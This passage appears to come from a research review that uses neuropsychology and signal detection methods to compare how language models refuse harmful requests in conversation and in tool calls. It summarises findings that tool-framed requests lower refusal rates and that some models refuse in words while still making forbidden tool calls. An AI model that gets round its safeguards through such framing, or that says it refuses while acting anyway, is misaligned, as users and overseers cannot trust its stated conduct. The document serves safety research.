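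As Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger, the double dissociations always became single ones, with regular items more robust than irregular items. The results were much the same whether they removed units or connections, weakened all the weights, or added random noise to the weights. They concluded that, apart from artifacts of small network size, a fully distributed network could produce only single dissociations.

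Language models are far larger than these networks, so such artifacts should be rarer when researchers remove scattered neurons. The risk is greater when researchers remove a large share of a layer's components. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has only eight attention heads per layer. A dissociation from removing one or two heads in such a model would be more convincing if it also appeared in larger models.

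### How training frequency and regularity combine

In Virginia Marchman's 1993 simulation of the English past tense, damage hurt regular verbs such as "walk" more than irregular verbs such as "go", which seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often during training, and Bullinaria argues that she mistook an effect of frequency for one of regularity. Frequent items, like regular ones, end training further past the threshold, so enough extra training can more than offset irregularity.

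He then varied the two factors together. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and changed how often the irregular items appeared. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, the two advantages nearly balanced. Light damage mostly affected the rare regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected the frequent irregular ones.

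With only one type of damage, this reversal is a resource artifact, because the lightly damaged network still does better on both kinds of item. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each type of damage, Bullinaria produced a true crossover, in which one damaged copy of the network did better than the other on regular items and worse on irregular items, even though no part of the network was specialized for either.

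Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion therefore needs an exception. A large, undivided network can produce a strong double dissociation, but only when two factors in its training are carefully balanced and it is damaged in two different ways. Bullinaria asks whether this is unnatural, but notes that languages tend to create such a balance because rare irregular words drop out of use or become regular, leaving mostly common ones.

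These simulations suggest the hypothesis that a model with only one refusal mechanism could still refuse less robustly in some formats than in others. If safety training consists mostly of prose conversations, refusal may end up well past its threshold in prose, but barely past it or short of it in rarer formats such as tool calls. Meta's training of Llama 3 fits the premise that tool calls get less safety training, since its safety work on tool use focused on search.

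The hypothesis leads to two predictions that would not follow from separate routes. General damage to the shared mechanism should end refusal in tool calls before it ends refusal in conversation, and the reverse order should be hard to produce. Giving a model as much practice at refusing in tool calls as in prose should also remove most of the difference in robustness. Neither prediction follows directly from Bullinaria's results, which come from networks with one hidden layer that learned a few hundred arbitrary pairings. A language model learns a great deal about harm and about code before safety training begins, and it may carry refusal over to a format in which it has had no practice.

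Training a network after damaging it may also change the dissociation. Bullinaria expects relearning on the original material to widen a gap between regular and irregular items, because learning favors the same items that damage spares. When frequency and regularity have opposite effects, relearning may turn a double dissociation into a single one, or a single one into a double. A researcher who ablates part of a language model and then fine-tunes it would therefore be measuring the effects of both steps.

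### Two curves from one learning rate

State-trace plots were supposed to be safer evidence than dissociations, since points that do not fit on one curve imply more than one underlying variable. In *State-Trace Analysis: Dissociable Processes in a Connectionist Network?*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) tested the method on a network whose workings they knew completely. The network learned to predict the next item in a sequence made up of two symbols. It copied the activity of its hidden units back into its input, which gave it a memory of earlier items.

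Some copies of the network learned sequences in which the first and third items of each triplet matched, and others learned sequences in which they differed. Yeates and colleagues ran every version at two learning rates, which determine how much each error changes the weights. They plotted learning of one type of sequence against learning of the other as training went on. They expected the points to fall on a single curve, because a faster learner would just move along it sooner.

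The points fell on two curves. At the higher learning rate, the network learned the matching sequences better relative to the others. A straight line through all the points explained 94.6% of the variation, and adding the learning rate to the prediction raised this to 98.1%. This regression is an imperfect test because state-trace logic allows a single curve of any rising shape, but the plot also shows two distinct curves. When Yeates and colleagues removed the memory and left only one layer of adjustable weights, the points fell on a single line that explained 99.4% of the variation.

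They explain that the first network has several processes, including two layers of weights that learn at the same time. Changing the learning rate altered how much each process contributed. Most psychologists would still call the network a single system. Yeates and colleagues conclude that a plot with two curves can reveal processes on a much finer scale than the systems researchers usually want to count. A single curve does not prove there is only one process either, because several may be changing together.

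Two language models usually differ in much more than a learning rate. If a plot of refusal in conversation against refusal in tool calls showed a separate curve for each model, the curves could differ because developers trained one model longer or more strongly. The plot would be more informative if all its points came from one model under different ablations.

### Ablating abilities in language models

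Plaut and Shallice designed their network to imitate a reading disorder. Nobody designs a language model to have separate parts for grammar and arithmetic, so any such parts must have developed during training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

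Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues gave every MLP neuron a score for each task:

$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}.$$

The first factor is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts. The second is how much a small change in that activation would affect the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds to the difference between "key" and "keys" and influences the choice of verb.

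The researchers ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) while the model did a different task. Ablating neurons chosen for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points, but reduced accuracy in the other three areas by less than half a percentage point. Ablating neurons chosen for formal reasoning had a similarly selective effect.

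| Area the ablated neurons came from | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Fall in accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language and formal reasoning show a wide crossover in very large networks, where artifacts of small network size are unlikely. This crossover is much stronger evidence of specialized components than any difference in behavior alone. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because its difference could plausibly have arisen by chance.

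Two checks suggest that the divisions between the four areas come from solving the tasks and not just from reading the prompts. Tasks in the same area often share vocabulary, so Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. This matched the four areas much less well than grouping by shared neurons did. They also tried GPT-2, a small older model that can handle most of the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons in GPT-2 separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

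The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues gave the neurons the values they would have had on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, rather than simply switching them off. When they used average values in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, performance on other language tasks fell by 6.2 points instead of 19.6. The effect was still selective, as performance in other areas fell by only 0.6 points. In a study of refusal, the equivalent would be to give neurons the values they have on a harmless version of the request. A large fall in refusal would then show that the neurons carry the difference between the harmful and harmless versions, but not that removing the neurons is enough to stop the model refusing.

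Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They compared formal skills, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, with functional skills, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of objects in boxes. They looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, where a circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model.

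Ablation can show that a component is necessary, but a researcher may break an ability by removing only a few of the parts it needs. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tested whether a circuit was sufficient. They left the circuit alone and gave everything outside it the values from an altered prompt with a different answer. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

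where $m$ is the score of the intact model, $m_\emptyset$ is its score when everything has the altered values, and $m_C$ is its score when only the circuit is left alone. If these are 0.8, −0.8 and 0.56, the faithfulness is $1.36/1.6 = 0.85$. Hanna and colleagues kept adding connections until each circuit reached at least that level. The average circuit used between about 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

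The circuits' connections did not divide neatly into formal and functional groups. For a typical pair of formal tasks, 15% of the connections found in either circuit were in both, compared with 11% for a pair of functional tasks and 11% for one task of each kind. The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues tested how well each circuit could do another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. All the formal tasks grouped together on this measure. The values are low, but they suggest that formal tasks share something that is not reflected in the overlap between their connections.

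The two studies look less contradictory given Han and colleagues' choice of cutoff. When they counted only the top 0.1% of neurons, tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of their neurons and tasks in different areas shared 3.0%. With the top 5%, the figures were 14.1% and 10.2%, close to those of Hanna and colleagues. The most important neurons for a task may be specialized, while a much larger set of less important ones is shared. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and units of analysis, so the cutoff is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, a claim that refusal in conversation and refusal in tool calls use different neurons would mean little unless it specified the cutoff.

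In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of the weight matrices to zero in five models of about a billion parameters each. They used tests adapted from the clinic to score 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to attention caused at least one symptom in 57% of outputs, and damage to the MLP layers did so in 59%. But MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage did more to disrupt fluency and the forms of words.

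The symptoms matched human aphasia poorly. Damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of the human samples. Human symptoms also tended to cluster, while the models' symptoms mostly did not. Earlier studies had reported that damaged language models reproduce particular types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance when they looked for it, but the differences were much larger. A familiar symptom in a damaged model is therefore weak evidence that the model is organized like a brain.

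### Controls for ablation experiments

A selective effect means little if random lesions of the same size also produce it. Researchers can check this by ablating many random sets with the same number of components. Hanna and colleagues similarly compared their circuits with random ones. Two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's connections would share only about 1% of their combined connections, so an overlap of 11% is well above chance.

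Random sets should also match the chosen set in layer and typical activation. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can badly damage a model. Hanna and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study that found "language neurons" by comparing activations on sentences and on lists of non-words. That method tends to pick out neurons with very large activations, and switching those off might harm almost any ability. Han and colleagues compared each area's neurons with sets of the same size from the other areas, instead of with random sets. This is a demanding test of selectivity because the neurons in the other areas are also important to the model.

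Lesions of the same size can cause different amounts of harm. Roll and colleagues compared attention and MLP damage in the same model, at the same layer and with the same fraction of weights removed. They also compared cases with similar numbers of symptoms, but they concede that these controls don't perfectly match overall harm. The problem gets worse as models grow. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

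In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) shows that unequal harm to two abilities can be misleading evidence of selective damage. He looked for components whose removal hurt a model's comprehension more than its production of text, or the reverse. He built three indices of selective damage, but all three mainly measured how much the ablation had damaged the model overall, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. In GPT-2, the worst damage to production was more than a hundred times the typical damage, so subtracting one kind of damage from the other mostly reproduced the larger number, and the most destructive ablations looked the most selective.

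For refusal, one solution would be to compare ablations that equally impair some other ability, such as answering harmless questions or making harmless tool calls correctly. Another would be to increase each ablation gradually and plot refusal in both formats at every step. Two ablations that trace the same curve may differ only in severity, but severity alone cannot explain clearly different curves.

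Researchers also need to test a lesion on data they did not use to choose it. Suppose someone ablates 1,000 attention heads one at a time and measures refusal on 50 requests in each format. If no head has a selective effect and each refusal is like a coin toss, the head that looks most selective would still typically show a gap of about 30 percentage points between the formats by chance. On new requests, that head's gap would average zero. Han and colleagues met a high standard by choosing neurons on one task and testing them on another. A study of refusal could choose components using requests about fraud, for example, and test them on requests about weapons.

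Two measurements can also correlate because they share a term. Saldaña Ulloa found that damage to comprehension correlated with damage to production, at 0.22 to 0.48 in three models, but both scores included the probability of the same target word. When he removed it, the correlation fell to 0.13, which was barely distinguishable from chance. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $a - b$ and $a - c$ still have a correlation of 0.5. Directions in a model's activations can have the same problem. Refused harmful requests contribute to both the harm direction and one version of the refusal direction, which could make the two look more alike than if researchers had calculated them from different requests.

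Finally, researchers have to check that a damaged model is still working. In one of Roll and colleagues' examples, a model with damaged attention was describing an ordinary scene of a boy and a girl when it broke off with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". Counting such phrases would have recorded a refusal. Counting missing tool calls as refusals can also mislead, because a model that can only repeat one sentence would never make a harmful call and would get a perfect score.

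## Behavioral comparisons of refusal across formats

Ablation requires access to a model's weights. Most comparisons of refusal across formats instead use intact models, including commercial ones that researchers can access only through an interface. Researchers put the same harmful request in two formats and compare how often the model refuses. The results resemble dissociations in neuropsychology, but that field's terms do not apply to them exactly.

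### Patients, tasks and lesions

| In neuropsychology | In studies of refusal | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Language model | Models do not start from one shared design |
| Task | Format | Formats also differ in wording, length and scoring |
| Lesion | None | A new format changes the input and leaves the weights as they were |

A neuropsychologist can call a patient's low score a failure because healthy people do well on the same task. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 84 percentage points lower for tool calls than for conversation, but nothing had damaged the model. Its scores are more like those of a healthy person who can repeat more digits in a native language than in a foreign one. The foreign-language task is harder, so the lower score doesn't show that the person has lost a memory system for foreign digits.

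The assumption of universality, that everyone starts with the same components, also fails for language models, which learn from different data. Even two versions of one model can differ sharply. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters, but one said yes too rarely and the other too readily.

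This weakens the argument from crossovers. The proof that a crossover excludes a single resource used the same two curves, $g_1$ and $g_2$, for both patients, but two language models can have different curves. If one developer trained its model to refuse harmful tool calls and another did not, the two models could cross over even if each had only one safety mechanism. Comparing several conditions within one model avoids this problem.

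### The same request with and without tools

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares refusal rates on 1,040 pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm. Both prompts in a pair express the same harmful intent, one directly and the other as a series of tool operations. Refusal rates were 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points lower for the tool versions.

| Model | Refusal of direct requests | Refusal of tool versions |
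|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

The drop in refusals depended on the type of harm. Models carried out more than half of the tool versions of requests involving harms such as fraud and discrimination, but they still refused most of those involving hate speech. A hateful message has to appear somewhere in the tool request, whereas a fraud can consist of steps that each look routine. The difference therefore fits the weaker-signal explanation, that some tool prompts contain less evidence of harm. But it would also arise if models had a separate refusal mechanism for tool calls that responded to hateful words but not to suspicious transactions.

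Gupta and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on how often a model refuses in general. They gave each of five models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first without tools and then with them. Simple programs checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data. The researchers then considered only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

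$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

This fraction ranged from 10% in Command R 7B to 52% in Qwen3-14B. Adding pressure to the tool prompt raised it to 66% in Qwen3-14B but made no difference in Llama-3.1-70B or Command R 7B, so most of the gap existed without pressure.

By design, $\Delta$ excludes requests that the model did not refuse in chat, but readers can work out what happened to those requests from the published rates.

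| Model | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls among requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, requests refused in chat were less likely to lead to an unsafe tool call. This correlation does not establish a shared mechanism, because two separate mechanisms would also agree more often than chance if both responded more strongly to blatant requests than to subtle ones.

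Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of their requests when they added tools, as *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* also did. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) kept the requests the same. It tested 11 models that accept images on three sets of harmful requests about pictures. The models either answered directly or could first call tools to zoom in on the picture, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it. The same judge scored the final answers in both conditions.

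On all three sets, every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them. The average increase ranged from 2.3 points in GPT-5.4 to 12.6 points in GLM-5V-Turbo. For five commercial models, Takehi and colleagues also varied the instructions that came with the request. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with minimal instructions and by 4.2 points with more structured ones. The structure of the instructions changed the rate by at most half a point.

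These increases are much smaller than Llama's 84-point gap. The studies are hard to compare because tools that inspect a picture do no harm, whereas tools in the other studies could carry out the harmful act. Still, having tools available may explain only a small part of the largest gaps.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the original request in a long context. They found that models that had refused without tools were less likely to refuse the more tool calls they made. This correlation is weak evidence, because a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to call more tools. A better test was to repeat the original request and picture just before the final answer, which reduced the rate of failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool results seemed to matter little, since models failed to refuse 34.2% of the time when a fake zoom tool returned the original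 picture and 34.0% of the time with a working one. These results suggest that the added context weakens the signal that triggers refusal, although repeating a request could also make a model more cautious in general.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse in words and make the forbidden tool call anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six leading models from early 2026. Their GAP benchmark gives models simulated tools that return sensitive data in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. The system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The dataset has 17,420 usable interactions, including 3,887 legitimate requests that served as a control.

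All six models sometimes refused in words and also attempted a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions where it refused in words (79%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its verbal refusals. The six models produced 219 such cases even when the system prompt stressed safety.

GAP has no chat-only condition because tools were always available. It compares two kinds of output from one interaction, rather than refusal in two formats. An advantage of this design is that both outputs come from the same model responding to the same prompt.

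To explain the conflict, Cartagena and Teixeira propose that partly independent processes produce text and choose tool calls, and that safety training mainly affects the first. They stress that this dual pathway account, which is close to the separate-routes reading, remains a hypothesis. They argue for it partly on the grounds that safety prompts made text refusals more common but left the rate of forbidden calls unchanged. However, the unchanged rate comes from comparing interactions with and without a program that blocked forbidden calls. The safety prompt greatly reduced forbidden calls. It raised the share of GPT-5.2's interactions with no forbidden calls from 31% to 73%, and the share rose in the other five models too.

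A single harm signal can also produce the conflict if the threshold for withholding a call is higher than for refusing in words. The GAP cases are therefore evidence against a single yes-or-no decision controlling both outputs, but not against one signal with two thresholds.

The order of events also matters. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, after all the tool calls had finished. A model might have looked up patient records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. Its refusal would have come late, but the refusal and the call would not be opposite judgments of the same information. This does not explain every case, because Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, observed agents that proposed unsafe actions after refusing. Some kept proposing them when the researchers blocked the actions.

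Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same conflict in seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models' only tool fetched a web page, and 33.6% of their calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal. The researchers then trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. If text and tool calls had entirely separate controls, this training should not have affected the calls. In three cases where models still used the tool normally for harmless requests, they made fewer calls for harmful ones but did not stop. This suggests that text and tool calls share some controls, but the researchers used only one random seed, and training can create a connection that did not exist before.

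### Is there a reverse case?

Turning the single dissociation into a double one would require a model that refuses more often in tool calls than in conversation. None of the three models in *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* did so, nor did any of the 11 that Takehi and colleagues tested. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that their models refused less often when they had tools.

Two models can swap rank between formats even when both refuse less often with tools. GPT-OSS-20b refused more direct requests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (85.2% versus 80.7%) but far fewer tool versions (45.0% versus 69.9%). Different companies trained the two models, so this crossover may only mean that Anthropic's training covered tool use better than OpenAI's did.

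Scoring rules can create what looks like a reverse case. Gupta and colleagues counted refusals in chat but unsafe calls when the model had tools. Treating every run without an unsafe call as a refusal would give the following results from their data.

| Model | Refused in chat | No unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 65% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 89% |

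Qwen3-14B would appear safer in chat and Mistral-7B safer with tools, each by a wide margin, but the second column also counts runs in which a model ignored the tools, asked a question or gave a harmful answer in prose. Command R 7B made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It made calls for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its high score partly reflects a general tendency not to use tools.

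The same problem affects GAP. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls of any kind in 74% of interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, the rate of making no forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to become safer when the system prompt encouraged tool use, with its overall rate rising from 21% to 50%, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind.

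Mistral-7B is a more interesting candidate in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues. It called the web tool for 7.8% of harmful requests and 95.3% of harmless ones, so it could clearly use the tool. Yet it gave a harmful answer without calling the tool for 59.5% of the harmful requests, so it seemed able to withhold a call but not an answer. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to have the opposite problem. It called the tool for 70.3% of harmful requests but never gave a harmful answer when it made no call.

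However, the harmless task was to summarize a web page, which requires fetching it. Mistral-7B may have skipped the harmful calls because it could answer from memory. Its calling rate was also low when the researchers replaced the harmful action in the request with a neutral one, which supports this explanation. Withholding a call is a refusal only if the model would have made the call for a comparable harmless request.

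Refusal does shift in opposite directions in different models when the change is an attached image instead of a tool. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank white image to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. Adding the image raised Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmful requests from 71.0% to 89.2%, but lowered the rate for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with reasoning on, from 90.7% to 71.0%.

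These two models show a double dissociation and a crossover on 655 harmful requests, with the same wording and scoring rule. It would be strange to infer one safety mechanism for text and another for text with a blank picture, even though the result would be impressive by the usual standards of neuropsychology. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests, and those results suggest a simpler explanation.

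### Other sources of a gap

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's own written refusal from two filters that a provider may add, one that screens requests and one that screens finished replies. If a filter recognized harmful prose but not harmful tool arguments, refusal rates would differ between prose and tool calls because of a separate safety mechanism outside the model.

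Refusal rates near 100% can hide the effect of a format change because they can't rise much further. Adding a blank image to text requests raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusal rate only from 96.9% to 98.5% on harmful requests, but from 50.3% to 77.6% on harmless ones.

Changes in wording are harder to avoid, because a request to call a tool normally has to mention tools. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote some requests that named the tool and others that gave only the goal. This made no significant difference in five models, but GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls about 10 percentage points less often when the request named the tool. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording within a single format. It gave 20 models five versions of each of 115 ambiguous requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On average, a model answered all five versions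 safely for 53% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For the remaining 25%, its safety depended on the version. Some of this variation may be random, because many of the models used random sampling to generate their answers. Even so, in a study that compares one conversational wording with one tool wording, such variation could look like an effect of format.

A model may also seem safe because it does not understand the format. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models and seven languages. When models made no tool call, only 2.0% of their replies were harmful, but some models had failed to understand the request or answer in its language rather than refused it. An obvious check for tool calls is to test whether the model makes correct calls for harmless requests that need the same tool.

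### Discriminability and criterion

Researchers also need to test harmless requests to interpret a real change in refusal. A model might refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or because it has become less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these explanations.

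The theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. The evidence from harmless requests follows a bell curve, and the evidence from harmful requests follows another of the same width but with a higher average. The model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

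$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) \approx 1.64$. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A higher criterion means that the model needs more evidence before it refuses.

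Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones in conversation. Its discriminability is $z(0.95) - z(0.20) \approx 1.645 + 0.842 \approx 2.49$, and its criterion is $-0.40$. If it refuses only 50% of the harmful requests as tool calls, how much of the drop reflects lower discriminability and how much reflects a shift in criterion depends on how often it refuses the harmless requests in that format.

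| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Tool calls, with a higher threshold | 50% | 0.6% | 2.49 | 1.24 |
| Tool calls, with less evidence from harmful requests | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests exactly as well as it does in conversation, and the 45-point gap comes entirely from a change in the criterion, $c$. In the third row, the threshold has not moved, but harmful requests look more like harmless ones. The criterion still changes because it depends on the midpoint between the two averages, which has moved. A change in $c$ alone therefore does not prove that the threshold moved.

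The second row is also hard to distinguish from similar cases in a small sample. A model with a true refusal rate of 0.6% would refuse one or two of 250 harmless requests on average. After the standard correction for rates of zero, its estimated discriminability would be about 2.9 if it refused none and 2.1 if it refused four.

For the two models that crossed over, Zhang and colleagues' results on harmless requests point to a change of criterion.

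| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, text only | 71.0% | 5.8% | 2.12 | 0.51 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, blank image | 89.2% | 23.0% | 1.98 | −0.25 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, text only | 90.7% | 22.9% | 2.06 | −0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, blank image | 71.0% | 3.0% | 2.42 | 0.66 |

With the picture, Kimi-VL refused more harmful and harmless requests, while MiMo-VL refused fewer of both. Although MiMo-VL refused far fewer harmful requests, it distinguished them from harmless ones slightly better. The added length explains little of these changes, because neutral filler text shifted the criterion, meaning the overall tendency to refuse, much less in both models.

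Across the 22 settings, the blank image clearly shifted the criterion in 17, making models stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Discriminability changed clearly in 11, usually for the worse. Pixtral-12B refused 48.2% of harmful requests as text and 23.8% with the image, but its refusals of harmless requests barely changed, from 3.6% to 4.2%. A higher threshold for refusal should have reduced both rates, so this model seems to have lost some ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

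These models process their input from left to right, so an image placed after a request cannot affect how the model processes the words of the request. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the image must have acted later, when the model was combining the request with the rest of the prompt or producing its answer.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same analysis to 13 models. (This is a different Gupta from the one who led the tool-call benchmark.) They kept the requests fixed and wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Ten open models received 850 requests, 600 of them harmful.

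System prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.55 when the prompt prioritized answering and 0.30 when it prioritized refusal. The criterion was lower with the refusal priority in all 13 models. The prompt's priority accounted for about 29% of the variation in criterion that the other factors did not explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, but did not significantly change discriminability. Discriminability ranged from about 1 to 4 across models.

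The results for the three frontier models are less reliable, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave them only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were harmful, so a different answer to one of them changes $H$ by 12.5 points. The main findings held when the researchers left out the frontier models. The researchers used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the judge, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models.

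Gupta and Tanwisuth varied system prompts, not formats, so they did not show that tool calls mainly change the criterion. Their result suggests that researchers could test this by using system prompts to move the criterion up and down in each format and plotting $H$ against $F$. If the points for conversation and tool calls fell on one curve, the formats would differ only in criterion, while two curves would mean that they differ in discriminability. This test would avoid a problem with the formulas for $d'$ and $c$, which assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If the evidence from harmful requests varied 1.5 times as much as the evidence from harmless ones, raising the threshold in the example above would change the calculated $d'$ from 1.94 to 2.49, although the model's ability to tell the two apart had not changed.

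### Failing to detect harm and failing to act on it

Signal detection theory treats refusal as a single comparison, whereas the separate-stages reading divides it into two steps. Uppaal and colleagues designed a behavioral test to distinguish failures at each step. They showed a model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely again, without its earlier answers, and asked whether an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal would be appropriate for each.

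If the model chose an unrestricted answer, its original mistake was classed as a detection failure. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, the mistake was classed as a policy-execution failure, because the model could recognize the need for limits but had given unsafe details anyway. Both failures were common among the 20 models, but the balance between them varied greatly. GPT-5.4's mistakes were more often policy-execution failures. Models with similar rates of unsafe answers could differ in which failure was more common.

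The test shows that a model can recognize the risk when asked about it, but not that it recognized the risk while writing the original answer. The question directs the model's attention to safety, so some apparent execution failures may have been detection failures at the time. A model that chooses an unrestricted answer may also have noticed the risk and judged it acceptable. In effect, the test is another comparison between two tasks, since judging a request is easier than answering it safely.

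Uppaal and colleagues also tested only ambiguous requests in single text exchanges, so their results provide little evidence about clearly harmful tool calls. A tool version of the test could give a model the same request and tool descriptions twice, once asking whether the call would be appropriate and once leaving the model free to make it. If the model answered no when asked but otherwise made the call, the tool descriptions had not made the harm undetectable. The cause could be a failure between detecting the harm and acting on it, or a lower threshold for criticizing a call than for withholding it.

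### What behavior can rule out

Refusal rates on harmful requests do not, by themselves, rule out any of the four interpretations. Researchers can rule out some versions of them by also testing harmless requests in both formats, or by recording the text and tool calls from the same reply.

| Result | Counts against | Remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discriminability, different criterion | A signal that separates harmful from harmless requests less well in one format | Different threshold, an equal drop in evidence for all requests, separate stages, separate routes |
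| Lower discriminability in tool calls | A different threshold as the only cause | Weaker signal, separate stages, separate routes |
| A refusal in words and a forbidden call in the same reply | One decision that controls both | Two thresholds on one signal, separate stages, separate routes |

A different threshold is therefore the easiest reading to rule out as a complete explanation, because it makes a definite prediction about harmless requests. The weaker-signal reading is harder to rule out. In the worked example, raising the threshold by 1.65 produces the same refusal rates as subtracting 1.65 from the evidence for every request, harmful or harmless. Testing more requests could not distinguish these two changes, because a model's answers depend only on the difference between the evidence and the threshold.

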